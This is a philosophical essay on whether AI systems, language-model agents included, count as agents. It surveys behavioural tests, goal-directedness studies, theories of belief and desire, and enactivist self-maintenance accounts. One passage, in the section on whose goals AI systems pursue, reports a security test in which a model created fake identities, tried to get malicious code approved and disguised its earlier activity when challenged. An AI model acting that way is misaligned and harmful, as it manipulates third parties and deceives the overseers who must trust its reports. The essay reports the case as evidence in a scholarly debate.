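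They reach a similar conclusion about systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards for successful behaviour shape the policy. After training, when the weights are frozen, the policy generally does not adapt. If someone swapped the left and right controls of a game, a network that had learned to play it would keep playing as before and lose. Retraining it with the swapped controls would produce a different policy, so the weights together with their training process pass the test.

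The thermostat passes only when we include its designers, who are people, so a sceptic could fairly say that its agency comes from them. This explanation fits training less well. People choose the reward and start the process, but the training procedure then finds a new policy without anyone working out what the policy should be. If the agency here also comes from people, they supply it in a very general form.

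Language models complicate the verdict on frozen weights because their behaviour can change within a session. Suppose someone swaps two of the tools Ana's assistant uses, so that "send" saves a draft and "save draft" sends the message. The assistant uses "send", reads that it has saved a draft, and might then try the other tool. If it does, it has responded to a change in what its actions do, even though its weights are the same. An assistant that does this reliably passes the test within that session.

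In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) build on the definition from *Discovering Agents* and count this kind of adaptation toward agency. They say a system has "functional agency" if it generates actions toward an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. They exclude the thermostat and place language models low on the scale. In their view, a language model represents only which responses tend to go with which prompts, while a human can imagine what would have happened after a different choice. They support these placements with argument rather than experiment. If a model learned to use the swapped tools, that would be some evidence that it represents more than they claim.

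The assistant's weights fix a single function from everything in the session so far to the next token, and this function did not change when the assistant discovered the swap. A critic could conclude that the assistant never adapted. But one could in principle also describe a mouse by a fixed rule that takes everything that has ever happened to it and gives what it does next, so if following a fixed rule for learning disqualifies the assistant, it should disqualify the mouse too.

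### Agency relative to a frame

The critic and the defender agree about what the assistant did but disagree about which changes count as adapting. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that all judgements about agency depend on such choices. They start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to reach that goal. They argue that checking any of these conditions requires first making a choice, and they call the set of choices a reference frame.

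To draw an agent's boundary, we may have to choose whether a stick belongs to the person holding it. To identify the source of an action, we have to choose which causes to include in the model. Goals are harder to identify, because some goal will fit any behaviour. A broken thermostat that always gives out 20 degrees can seem to have the goal of giving out 20 degrees. In the mathematical version of this problem, we suppose that a system gets the same reward whatever it does. Everything it does is then optimal, so its behaviour can never prove us wrong. We need a principle that rules out such empty goals.

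*Discovering Agents* contains a similar warning about its own method. If the experimenter leaves the cheese out of the model but includes the mouse's position, the procedure labels the position, rather than the cheese, as the goal, even though the mouse behaves in the same way.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but their examples don't establish that. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. The speed of a train also depends on what we measure it against, but once we choose to measure it against the track, the speed isn't a matter of opinion. Similarly, whether the thermostat alone adapts to the cooling unit and whether the thermostat and its designers together adapt are different questions, so their different answers don't conflict. Some frames are also more useful than others. Abel and colleagues suggest choosing frames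 by how well they predict or explain, and a frame in which a rock wants to be a rock does poorly by that standard.

### Goal-directedness in language models

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on grids that it had to cross one square at a time. The model received the whole grid as text. The grids came in five sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and six wall densities. The model made ten attempts at each of ten grids per combination, for 3,000 attempts in total. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls.

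The researchers then reflected the grids, rotated them, or swapped the start with the goal, which kept the difficulty the same. They found no statistically significant difference in any of their measures. This repeats the dot experiment on a larger scale. A device that merely favoured the right would have done much worse with the goal on the left, so the result is strong evidence against that kind of explanation.

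Assuming that the model wants to reach the goal predicts most of what it does, but not its pursuit of useless keys. When it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded in all 100 attempts. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the now useless key in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves went toward the key. In another grid with two equally short routes, it picked up a useless key on one of them 67 per cent of the time. Perhaps the model has learned a habit of going after keys, or perhaps the instructions, which explained what keys were for, made this one seem worth having.

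A model can also fail because it lacks the skill rather than because it isn't trying. To separate the two, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compared each model with what it could have achieved by making full use of its own abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result within its abilities − random result).

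In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each reading was inexact, so several readings were better than one. The researchers first tested how accurately the model measured a block when that was its only task, and then simulated the towers it could have built with that accuracy. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres and the model could have built one of 18, but it builds one of 17. Its score is (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that measures poorly would still score 1 if it built towers as tall as its accuracy allowed.

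Everitt and colleagues gave eight models this task and three harder ones, with three, four or five blocks and 30 runs of each version. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. They all took fewer readings when measuring was only one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but the model still fell short of its full abilities.

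The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. But the researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025, and developers have since replaced the models, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The scores also measure only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have taught a model to keep its answers short or finish promptly, and a model that measures only once may be pursuing that goal very well. A high score is also not enough to make something an agent. A working thermostat uses its full capability to keep the room at the chosen temperature, so it would presumably score close to 1, although it fails the test in *Discovering Agents*.

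### Whose electricity, and whose goal

None of these results depends on who powers or repairs the system. GPT-OSS-20B would have taken the same routes through the grids if it had run on solar panels that it repaired itself. Someone who believes that a system can't be an agent if people have to power and repair it could accept every measurement above and still hold that view. But they would need to explain why this dependence matters, since it makes no difference to how well goals predict the system's behaviour or how the system responds to a change.

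The tests also do not depend on where a goal comes from. A householder chose the 20 degrees, and the researchers put the tower in the prompt. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) explicitly adopts a working definition that allows any agent to have any goal. Miehling and colleagues likewise require that a system find its own means, but not that it set its own ends. A robot programmed to seek out sugar could therefore get the same score as a bacterium swimming toward it, although only the bacterium needs the sugar to stay alive.

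## Goals and representations without life

Many philosophers think that whether a system is an agent depends on what goes on inside it, not only on how it behaves. Some accounts require an agent to represent its surroundings, have goals and act because of both, but don't require it to be alive.

### A robot, a company and a language model

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit define an agent by three features:

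- It has representational states, which register how things are.
- It has motivational states, which specify how it requires things to be.
- It can process these states and intervene when the world fails to match what it requires.

Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it has a representation of the world, a goal and the ability to act on them. So does List and Pettit's main example, a simple robot that sets fallen bottles and glasses upright on a table. Its sensors register which objects are on their sides, its program specifies that they should be standing, and its wheels and grippers stand them up. It must do this with objects of different sizes, at different distances and angles. A thermostat has a sensor, a setting and a switch, but it does the same thing every time, whereas an agent should keep pursuing its goal as circumstances change. Since circumstances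 can change a little or a lot, this criterion doesn't draw an exact line between agents and devices.

A company can have the three features too. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List argues that this is literally true. Economists use the same models of rational choice to explain the behaviour of firms and people, and List thinks they can't make sense of firms without them. He argues that if we need a property to explain what something does, we have a provisional justification for believing that the thing has it, as we do with gravity. The argument doesn't cover pedestrians who happen to be on the same street, because attributing a shared goal to them explains nothing. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), List applies the same reasoning to many AI systems. He adds that a successful explanation is only evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is only evidence that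 someone can drive.

The main objection is that only the members of a company act. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, traces it to the philosopher Manuel Velasquez, who held that companies have only "as if" intentions, unlike people, who have intentions in their conscious minds. But a company's decision can differ from what most of its members want. Suppose three directors will open a factory only if the site is both safe and profitable, and they vote on each point separately. Ada thinks it is both, Ben thinks it is only safe, and Cleo thinks it is only profitable. Each point passes by two votes to one, so the company opens the factory, although two directors think it shouldn't.

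In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) exclude companies for a different reason. A marionette can behave in very complex ways, but we explain each movement by the puppeteer's thoughts about it. Similarly, if Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer must file the papers, and the explanation will include the lawyer's beliefs about what Microsoft is doing. They conclude that Microsoft has no real beliefs or desires. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the puppeteer is separate from the marionette while the lawyer is part of the company. They would need to show that a whole cannot have goals if its parts think about what it does.

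Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, also finds List and Pettit's three features in AI systems. If someone tells a robot arm to move a bowl to the sink, the camera image and the activity in its neural network represent the scene, the instruction supplies the goal, and the arm does the moving. In a language model, Dai suggests, the weights and the activity they produce are the representations, the prompt and the fine-tuning supply the motivation, and the model acts by generating text. The language model fits less well, since a model answering a question about French kings isn't correcting anything in its environment. Ana's assistant fits better, because Maria doesn't know about the new time and the assistant can change that by sending her a message.

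We might still doubt that a language model represents anything. In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any system able to generalise to goals requiring several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and they show how to extract this model from the system's policy. The system needs a more accurate model to pursue more complex goals, or to pursue goals more successfully. These results make it hard to claim that a very flexible system merely reacts. However, an observer might be able to extract a model from a system that never uses it as one.

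### Learning from consequences

The philosopher Fred Dretske addressed this worry by requiring that an internal state come, through learning, to cause behaviour because of what it indicates. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates the idea with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. When the bird pecks and the pellet tastes good, a connection forms between that state and pecking. The connection formed because the state indicates red pellets, so Dretske says the bird now pecks because it "thinks" there is a red pellet in front of it.

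A thermostat also has a state that occurs at low temperatures and turns on the heating, but somebody wired it that way. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, inherited its response. Dretske counted neither as an agent, because neither had learned to respond as it does. Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning should matter more than evolution or design. Butlin mostly accepts Dretske's view but defends it only partly, arguing that an agent needs some independence from what its designers knew. Dretske concluded that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because he thought nothing artificial could be a product of learning. Neural networks undermine that conclusion, since people build them but training determines how they respond.

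Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too permissive. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. During training it received the correct label after each guess, and an algorithm adjusted its weights. It might have developed an internal pattern that correlates with pandas and produces the label "panda", and the pattern would have acquired this role because of that correlation. That would satisfy Dretske's conditions, but AlexNet performs a function, as a heart does, and doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

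Reinforcement learning differs in two ways. The system receives a reward instead of the correct answer, and what it does affects what it encounters next. Suppose that in a simple game a player can grab a coin worth 1 point, which ends the round, or pick up a key worth nothing that opens a door to a treasure worth 10. In Q-learning, a common method, the system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the rewards that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each action it calculates an error:

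R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

R is the reward it has just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. Say that γ is 0.9, all estimates start at zero, and the system corrects each one by half the error. The first time it opens the door, the error is

10 + 0 − 0 = 10,

and its estimate for opening the door rises to 5. The next time it picks up the key, the error is

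0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5,

and its estimate for picking up the key rises to 2.25. The coin is worth only 1, so the system now prefers the key, even though the key scores nothing by itself.

For Butlin, a system is an agent if it has learned to do things because of what they lead to. AlexNet couldn't have learned in this way, because its label for one picture had no effect on which picture came next. A robot programmed to go efficiently through one particular maze takes useful steps, but it didn't learn to take them.

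Because agency here depends on a system's history, Butlin sometimes classifies systems differently from the behavioural tests. On Butlin's account, a game-playing network remains an agent after engineers freeze its weights, although it generally fails the test of Kenton and colleagues. If engineers train a second network by giving it the first one's move in each situation, the copy could play identically, but Butlin denies that it is an agent because its training never took account of what moves lead to. This distinction explains why the two networks play as they do, but it is less useful for predicting what a network will do next, because attributing the same goal to both predicts their moves equally well.

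Language models that have only learned to predict text are not agents on Butlin's account. In training, a model's guess at the next word doesn't affect which text it sees next. When people use the model to write, its words become part of its input, but it never learned to take advantage of that. A model does meet Butlin's condition if it is then trained by reinforcement to complete tasks in which each use of a tool changes what it reads next. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, calls reinforcement learning algorithms the basis for agency in artificial systems. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin adds that systems which search ahead with a model of their environment are capable of something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons". *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agency by a similar ability, the ability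 to model what would happen if one acted differently, and allows that machines could have it.

### Desires in a text file

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that most theories of belief and desire already apply to some AI systems. Their main examples are the residents of Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident consists of a language model, a text file of memories and a program that connects them. The program records what the resident observes, and the model picks out important memories, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. One resident's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. This resident invited everyone in town, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in the plans.

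Some philosophers hold that to want a party is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and the resident was disposed to act in those ways. Others, including Dennett, look for the interpretation that makes the best sense of behaviour, and it is hard to see what connected the resident's conversations unless it wanted the party. Jerry Fodor held that wanting requires internal states that have meaning and cause behaviour roughly as everyday psychology supposes. The resident's file contains a sentence about the party, which has a meaning and affects what the resident does.

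Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that their argument may not hold on some theories of belief and desire. Eric Schwitzgebel defines belief partly by dispositions to have conscious experiences, so the residents would be borderline believers at best if they lacked those dispositions. On another theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case. A third defines beliefs and desires by how human minds work, which could exclude machines that work differently. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also don't extend their argument to a language model by itself, because they doubt that its desires are stable enough.

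Something is functioning as a goal even if, as a sceptic might say, the resident is only playing a part. An actor whose script tells him that he wants to give a party will also invite people, though he may not want a party. But we can explain the actor's behaviour by his wish to be paid, and he stops inviting people when the play is over. If training has given the language model some other goal, such as following instructions, then perhaps the party is only a means to it. If there is no such goal, it is hard to say what the resident wants instead. In either case, the sceptic has to explain why functioning as a goal isn't enough.

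The philosopher Luciano Floridi avoids this argument by not requiring beliefs or desires. He and Jeff Sanders proposed three conditions for agency:

- Interactivity: the system and its environment affect each other.
- Autonomy: the system can change its own state without an immediate outside cause.
- Adaptability: experience can change the rules by which it changes state.

A robot vacuum cleaner that starts by itself and learns the layout of a room meets all three, at least in a simple way. A basic thermostat meets only the first.

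Floridi has since described current AI as a new form of agency without human-like intelligence. List contrasts this with the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig that people will one day recognise today's most advanced language models as the first true examples of artificial general intelligence. We can apply Floridi's three conditions without settling that dispute. But they are easy to meet, and someone who thinks that acting requires a reason won't think adaptability is enough.

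### Whose goals are they?

Many people would answer all of these accounts in the same way. Ana wanted Maria to know about the meeting, and her assistant merely carried out her wish. van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, make a similar point about a Mars rover, which has no say in whether it will explore. The argument has three premises:

- People set the goals of AI systems.
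- An agent must have goals of its own.
- A goal that someone else has set is not the system's own.

The first premise is mostly true of final goals. Chai and Railton observe that passengers choose where a driverless car goes, and engineers decide what a coding system should build, but the machine still has to find the intermediate goals. Fourie describes a security test that the UK's AI Security Institute ran on Anthropic's model Mythos 5. While pursuing the goal it had been given, the model researched the people who maintained some software, created fake identities and tried to persuade one of the maintainers to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, the model altered its earlier activity to make that activity look harmless. Fourie treats this as anecdotal evidence that a system can adopt intermediate goals nobody programmed. Training can also leave a system with tendencies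 nobody chose, which may be why GPT-OSS-20B picked up keys that opened nothing.

The second premise is too strong if it means that every action must serve a goal of one's own. A burglar who steals a painting for a client gets that goal from the client, but breaking the window is still his action. A defender of the premise could reply that the burglar has a goal of his own, which is to earn the fee. The premise would then require only that an agent have at least one goal of its own, and the argument would depend on what makes a goal one's own.

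The third premise conflicts with what we say about people and animals. Robins keep away from hawks and approach earthworms because earlier robins that failed to do so left few descendants. The forum post *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* credits evolution with developing the brain's learning algorithms and reward functions, which is close to what engineers do for a machine. Yet nobody says a hungry robin is pursuing evolution's goal instead of its own.

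A goal can be someone's own even if other people instilled it for their own purposes. Parents who want a musician in the family may raise their daughter to love the violin, and if she grows up loving it, the love is hers. We would be less sure if they had hypnotised her into practising. The parents have a purpose in both cases, so that can't explain the difference. Likewise, the fact that a company has purposes when it trains a model, while evolution has none, doesn't by itself show that the model's goals aren't its own.

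Perhaps agency depends on how an individual's own past shapes its goals. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think an agent's actions and goals must depend on what it has learned and done, how it can act, and its surroundings, and that its actions must change these in turn. A cat that has taken to pushing glasses off the table meets this requirement. They think the language models of 2024 did not, but suggest that a system designed like the residents of Smallville, with further tools, might. Single-celled organisms also fail, because they seem to react as their species does rather than in ways they have learned as individuals. On this view, a future machine could be an agent but a bacterium would not be, the reverse of what many critics of machine agency expect.

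Others look for the ability to revise one's goals. Chai and Railton say that agents in nature form and change their final goals as well as their plans. Dai describes a view, drawn from the philosopher Charles Taylor, that agency means actively deciding according to one's own desires, and concludes that AI does not qualify. If deciding in this way requires judging which desires are worth having, the view also excludes cats and newborn babies. Another possibility is that a goal belongs to a system if it comes from the system's need to keep itself alive.

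Each of these proposals is more plausible than the third premise. A machine could in principle satisfy the first two, even though people built it and gave it its first goals. For present systems, the argument does show something about authorship. The wish to tell Maria about the meeting came from Ana, and the assistant would have sent a different message if she had asked for one. But it doesn't follow that the assistant did nothing, just as it doesn't follow that the burglar with a client did nothing.

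### A profile instead of a line

These accounts require different things, and many systems have some of them without the others. Chai and Railton therefore propose describing each system by a profile of seven capacities. They don't score their examples, so the entries here are rough:

| Capacity | Sponge larva | Robot vacuum cleaner | Ana's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representing its surroundings, its own state and its options | Light, threats | Room map, dust level | Messages, results from tools |
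| Having goals and using resources to reach them | A place to settle | A clean floor | Whatever Ana asks for |
| Estimating how good each option is | Little or none | Very limited | Can compare options in words |
| Selecting and starting behaviour | Swims, dodges, settles | Starts and stops | Chooses tools and wording |
| Planning and monitoring itself | None | Limited | Many steps, with checks |
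| Learning from mistaken expectations | Little or none | Updates its map | Within a session, or through saved notes |
| Doing all this without outside control | Considerable | Considerable while cleaning | Depends on its permissions |

The assistant can plan far better than the larva, but the larva needs nobody to give it a task, so they have no obvious ranking. The capacities also work together. A map of the room is useful to the vacuum cleaner because the machine has a floor to clean and can choose when to start. A motion-sensitive light switch only gives a fixed response to a fixed signal, and we hardly think of it as an agent.

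We can use a system's profile to judge what to expect of it. A system that can learn but not plan may improve at a familiar job and still fail at one that requires preparation.

But somebody still has to choose the capacities and decide how much of each is enough. Fourie mentions two other lists. Leonard Dung uses goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality, while Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel use autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Learning is a separate item on Chai and Railton's list but not on the other two, so a system that never learns could look more like an agent on one list than on another.

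Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil want to keep a dividing line between agents and other things because we treat the two differently. For example, if a cat likes pushing things off tables, we stop leaving mugs there. They add that we trust people but only rely on machines. The mug example doesn't support a single line very well, because people also pick up their cables before a robot vacuum cleaner starts. In both cases, people are adjusting to a particular thing the cat or machine does. Trust is a better example, but it requires much more than agency, since few people trust a cat not to knock over a mug.

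Fourie has a different complaint, that a profile doesn't tell us what type of agency a system has. The alternative is a typology that combines three distinctions: moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. They give eight combinations:

| | Individual | Collective |
|---|---|---|
| Moral, human | An adult (conventional) | A nation blamed for past wrongs (contested) |
| Legal, human | A competent adult (conventional) | A people in a claim for reparations (contested) |
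| Moral, non-human | An AI system as a moral agent (controversial) | A company as a moral agent (contested) |
| Legal, non-human | An animal or AI system (controversial) | A company or state (conventional) |

Fourie mainly aims to separate legal agency from moral agency. A company can sign a contract whether or not it has a conscience, so a legislature could ask whether an AI system's actions should have legal effects without first deciding whether the system can be morally responsible. This is useful for law, but the typology has no place for agency that is neither moral nor legal. A cat stalking a bird is acting, and on Chai and Railton's view so is a vacuum cleaner looking for dust, but neither is exercising a legal power or making a moral choice.

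None of the three lists includes staying alive as a separate capacity. If we added self-maintenance to Chai and Railton's seven, a bacterium would score far higher on it than the vacuum cleaner or Ana's assistant. We would need to know what staying alive contributes to agency to decide whether self-maintenance belongs on the list.

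## Agency as self-maintenance

Staying alive might give a system a goal that nobody else has to supply. A thermostat that lets the hall get cold fails by the householder's standard but is itself unharmed, whereas a bacterium that runs out of food eventually falls apart. Some biologists and philosophers think this difference separates agents from devices. In their view, only a system that keeps itself in existence has an intrinsic norm, meaning a standard of success that comes from its own organisation and not from a designer or user. Many of them are enactivists, who hold that minds develop from what living bodies do to sustain themselves and deal with their surroundings.

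### Metabolism and need

In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the philosopher Hans Jonas started from metabolism. A living body lasts by replacing its matter, unlike a stone, which keeps the same matter. When a person eats bread, some of it becomes part of their body. A car also takes in fuel, but the petrol burns and leaves as exhaust without becoming part of the engine. Jonas concluded that an organism is free of any particular matter but can never stop needing more. He called this "needful freedom", and thought this need makes the surroundings matter to the organism. By this comparison, a computer's electricity is like the car's petrol, because it leaves the chips as heat without becoming part of them.

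In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described this self-renewal more precisely and called it autopoiesis. An autopoietic system continuously produces the components and boundary that make it up. A cell's chemistry makes the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals from drifting apart. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than itself.

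Autopoiesis is all or nothing, since a cell either goes on producing itself or doesn't. In 2005, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that autopoiesis alone can't explain how things can go better or worse for a living organism. He added adaptivity, the ability to detect a drift toward the limits of survival and act to counter it. Enactivists also stress precariousness, the condition of a system that would fall apart if its own activity stopped. A stone isn't precarious, and neither is a file of trained weights, which can sit unread on a disk for years.

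### Parts that maintain one another

In *Investigations* (2000), the biologist Stuart Kauffman argued that a physical system can act on its own behalf only if it reproduces itself and carries out at least one work cycle, in which it uses energy to do work and returns to a state from which it can do so again. Doing work requires constraints. Gunpowder that burns in the open gives off heat and smoke, but in a cannon it drives out the ball because the barrel lets the gas expand in only one direction. Making the barrel also took work. In an organism, constraints direct energy into work, and some of that work builds more constraints. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), Jaeger uses this to distinguish organisms from candle flames and hurricanes, which also last only as long as energy flows through them but don't build constraints in this way.

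The philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio developed the idea into what they call closure of constraints. For them, a constraint channels a process without being used up by it. An enzyme speeds up a reaction and is unchanged afterwards, although it wears out over a longer period. A system has closure if each of its constraints depends on another for its production or upkeep and helps to produce or maintain another in turn. Jaeger illustrates this with a cell:

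| Part of the organisation | What it does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Makes proteins, fats and other large molecules | Nutrients that transport brings in, and enzymes that work only in the right inner conditions |
| Inner conditions | Let new proteins fold and membranes assemble | Transport, which keeps the balance of salts steady |
| Transport | Brings in nutrients and removes waste | A membrane and pumps that synthesis supplies and that assemble in the right inner conditions |

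If transport stops, the balance of salts inside the cell changes, new proteins fold badly, and the cell can no longer replace its pumps. Closure means that the cell makes the parts that channel matter and energy, although it takes in both from outside.

A data centre has a little of this organisation. Its cooling system protects the chips, and some of the chips may run the program that controls the cooling. But neither can make a replacement when the other wears out.

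### A bacterium and a sugar gradient

In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde turned these ideas into a definition of agency. As Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, report, they compared definitions from fields as different as robotics and psychology and found a shared core: "a system doing something by itself according to some goals or norms". They then proposed three conditions, each necessary and together sufficient:

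- Individuality: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so distinguishes itself from its environment.
- Normativity: the system's self-maintenance determines what counts as success or failure for it.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its interaction with the environment, which it regulates according to its norms.

Their standard example is a bacterium climbing a sugar gradient. An *E. coli* cell swims roughly straight for a second or so, tumbles, and sets off in a new random direction. Its receptors and the chemistry behind them compare the current sugar level with the level a few seconds earlier. If the level is rising, the cell tumbles less often, so its runs toward the sugar last longer and it drifts up the gradient without steering.

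The cell meets the individuality condition because its metabolism makes its enzymes and the membrane that separates it from the water. It meets the normativity condition because the needs of this metabolism make sugar good for the cell and poison bad for it, whatever anyone else thinks. It meets the condition of interactional asymmetry because it drives its own motors and changes how often it tumbles. If a current had carried it to sugar, it would have benefited without acting. Barandiaran and Almendros make a similar point about a hospital patient. A nurse's care serves the patient's norms, but it is the nurse's action.

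The bacterium doesn't always swim toward what it needs, though. In 1969, the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims toward some chemicals that it can't use as food. Its receptors detect a chemical, not whether it will keep the cell alive. A critic could say that the receptors are no different from the metal strip in a thermostat, with evolution as the designer. An enactivist can reply that swimming toward a useless chemical is a mistake by the norm of the cell's own survival. That is a fair answer, but it weakens the role of the norm. Survival becomes the standard for whether the swimming has gone well or badly, while inherited receptors determine where the cell swims.

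### Language models and the three conditions

Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that their verdict depends on the choice of theory. If having a mind means drawing inferences from representations of the world, they write, it is hard to deny that language models are agents. They think this view makes agency too easy to attain, so they apply the 2009 conditions instead.

A language model fails the individuality condition because people create and maintain it, and its own activity doesn't produce it or even directly affect it. Barandiaran and Almendros also find it hard to say what the individual would be. The text changes with every request, the model is a fixed set of operations on that text, and the hardware works the same way whatever it processes.

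The model fails the normativity condition because nothing it writes puts its existence at risk. People chose the error measure used in training, and the model doesn't have to keep itself going in order to operate. Barandiaran and Almendros call its text "purpose-structured", because the model learned from text that people wrote for a purpose, and "purpose-bounded", because further training keeps the output within limits that people accept. In their view, neither gives the model a purpose of its own.

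The result for interactional asymmetry is mixed. A prompt starts the model, and Barandiaran and Almendros compare what follows to something rolling downhill. But each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next, so the model partly shapes its own course. Engineers can increase this effect by adding memory, planning, self-checking, tools and other models. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a model with these aids to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and regains some control of his life by leaving himself notes and photographs.

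| Condition | Bacterium | Language model alone | Model with a loop, memory and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Normativity | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Interactional asymmetry | Met | Partly met | Met to a greater extent |

Some of the evidence behind these verdicts fits the chatbots of 2023 better than current systems. Barandiaran and Almendros write that a model has no memory or internal state, but an assembled system has a cache during the session and often a file of notes that outlasts it. They also describe the model as passively answering prompts, but Ana's assistant could start every morning at seven, read her calendar and write to people without anyone typing a prompt. Somebody had to set the schedule, but the bacterium didn't choose its receptors either, so this alone doesn't make the assistant passive.

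Two other claims have dated as well. One is that models never realise they have made a mistake unless someone prompts them. Models trained to reason step by step now often go back and correct a step before anyone points it out. The other is that systems built on language models do far worse than people on tests that require many steps. Barandiaran and Almendros say that errors can build up when nobody is there to catch them, and imagine a cake mixture of eggshells, salt and flour that ends up in the fridge. If each step has a 98 per cent chance of being right and one mistake ruins the cake, a recipe with 35 steps works only about half the time:

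0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49.

A system that detects and corrects its mistakes can do much better than this, and current systems finish many programming tasks that would take a skilled person hours.

These changes strengthen the case for interactional asymmetry but hardly affect the other two conditions. Ana's assistant may correct a wrong date, but the error wouldn't have threatened its existence, and the standard it applies comes from its training and from her. So the conclusion that language models aren't agents in this sense depends on the premise that a system must produce or sustain itself to be an agent, not on the outdated claims.

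### A library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros don't think it is enough to say what language models are not. They distinguish an operation, which an outside observer defines by its result, from an action, whose purpose comes from the agent performing it. A machine and a person can perform the same task, as an operation in one case and an action in the other:

| Machine | Either | Human |
|---|---|---|
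| Operation | Task | Action |
| Automaton | Performer | Agent |
| End state | Goal | Purpose |

"Transforming Agency" calls a language model an "interlocutor automaton" and a "library-that-talks". It is an automaton because it can carry out long sequences of operations without supervision but can't define its own identity or norms. It is an interlocutor because it holds conversations and also stands between its users and the huge body of writing it learned from.

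Barandiaran and Almendros also explain why talking to this library feels like talking to someone. People sometimes rehearse a conversation with an absent friend and imagine the friend's replies. With a chatbot, the replies come from outside the user's mind, but the user still imagines that somebody is giving them. They conclude that the conversation is a real experience, although only one side has an agent.

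They dislike the popular description of language models as "stochastic parrots", which repeat patterns at random, partly because real parrots are living agents that can adapt to their surroundings. They also reverse Floridi's description of AI as agency without intelligence, suggesting that it is collective intelligence without agency.

The name suits a chatbot better than an assistant that works alone for hours. When the assistant runs a program, reads the error message and changes the code, nobody is there to imagine they are talking with someone. Barandiaran and Almendros allow that if "autonomous agent" just means a system that effectively performs a sequence of tasks, language models with the right additions might already qualify. Chai and Railton could accept most of this description, but would disagree mainly about whether "agent" should be reserved for something that has purposes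 of its own.

### Organisms and algorithms

Jaeger argues more broadly that no algorithm is an agent, and that more data or computing power won't turn an algorithm into one. He bases this on three contrasts between organisms and algorithms.

The first is autopoiesis, which means that organisms manufacture themselves and so have at least the goal of continuing to exist. Algorithms get their goals from people, even when those goals are as general as finding patterns in text. Jaeger concludes that an algorithm can act only on behalf of a real agent. A burglar working for a client also acts on someone else's behalf, but Jaeger could reply that the burglar has his own life to maintain.

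He also contrasts how organisms and algorithms are embodied. Engineers separate software from hardware so that one machine can run many programs. In a cell, the DNA encodes enzymes needed to read it, and these enzymes work only after folding into shape in conditions that the whole cell maintains. The cell's "software" therefore helps build the "hardware" that keeps it working. A program doesn't build the chip it runs on, and people can store, erase and reload it without affecting how well it performs.

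This difference is real, but it is less clear why it should prevent a program from acting. Laboratories keep bacteria in freezers for years, and the thawed cells are still alive. Jaeger could answer that a frozen cell isn't doing anything, and that it has to maintain itself again once it is warm. Ana's running instance would also disappear if the computer stopped, but writing to Maria does nothing to keep the computer running. The important difference therefore seems to be self-maintenance again, not the possibility of storage.

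Finally, Jaeger borrows a distinction between small and large worlds from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, every problem has a definite starting point, goal and set of possible steps. In a large world, information is scarce and often misleading, and an organism must first work out what is relevant. Jaeger says an algorithm operates in a small world, all of which is accessible to it.

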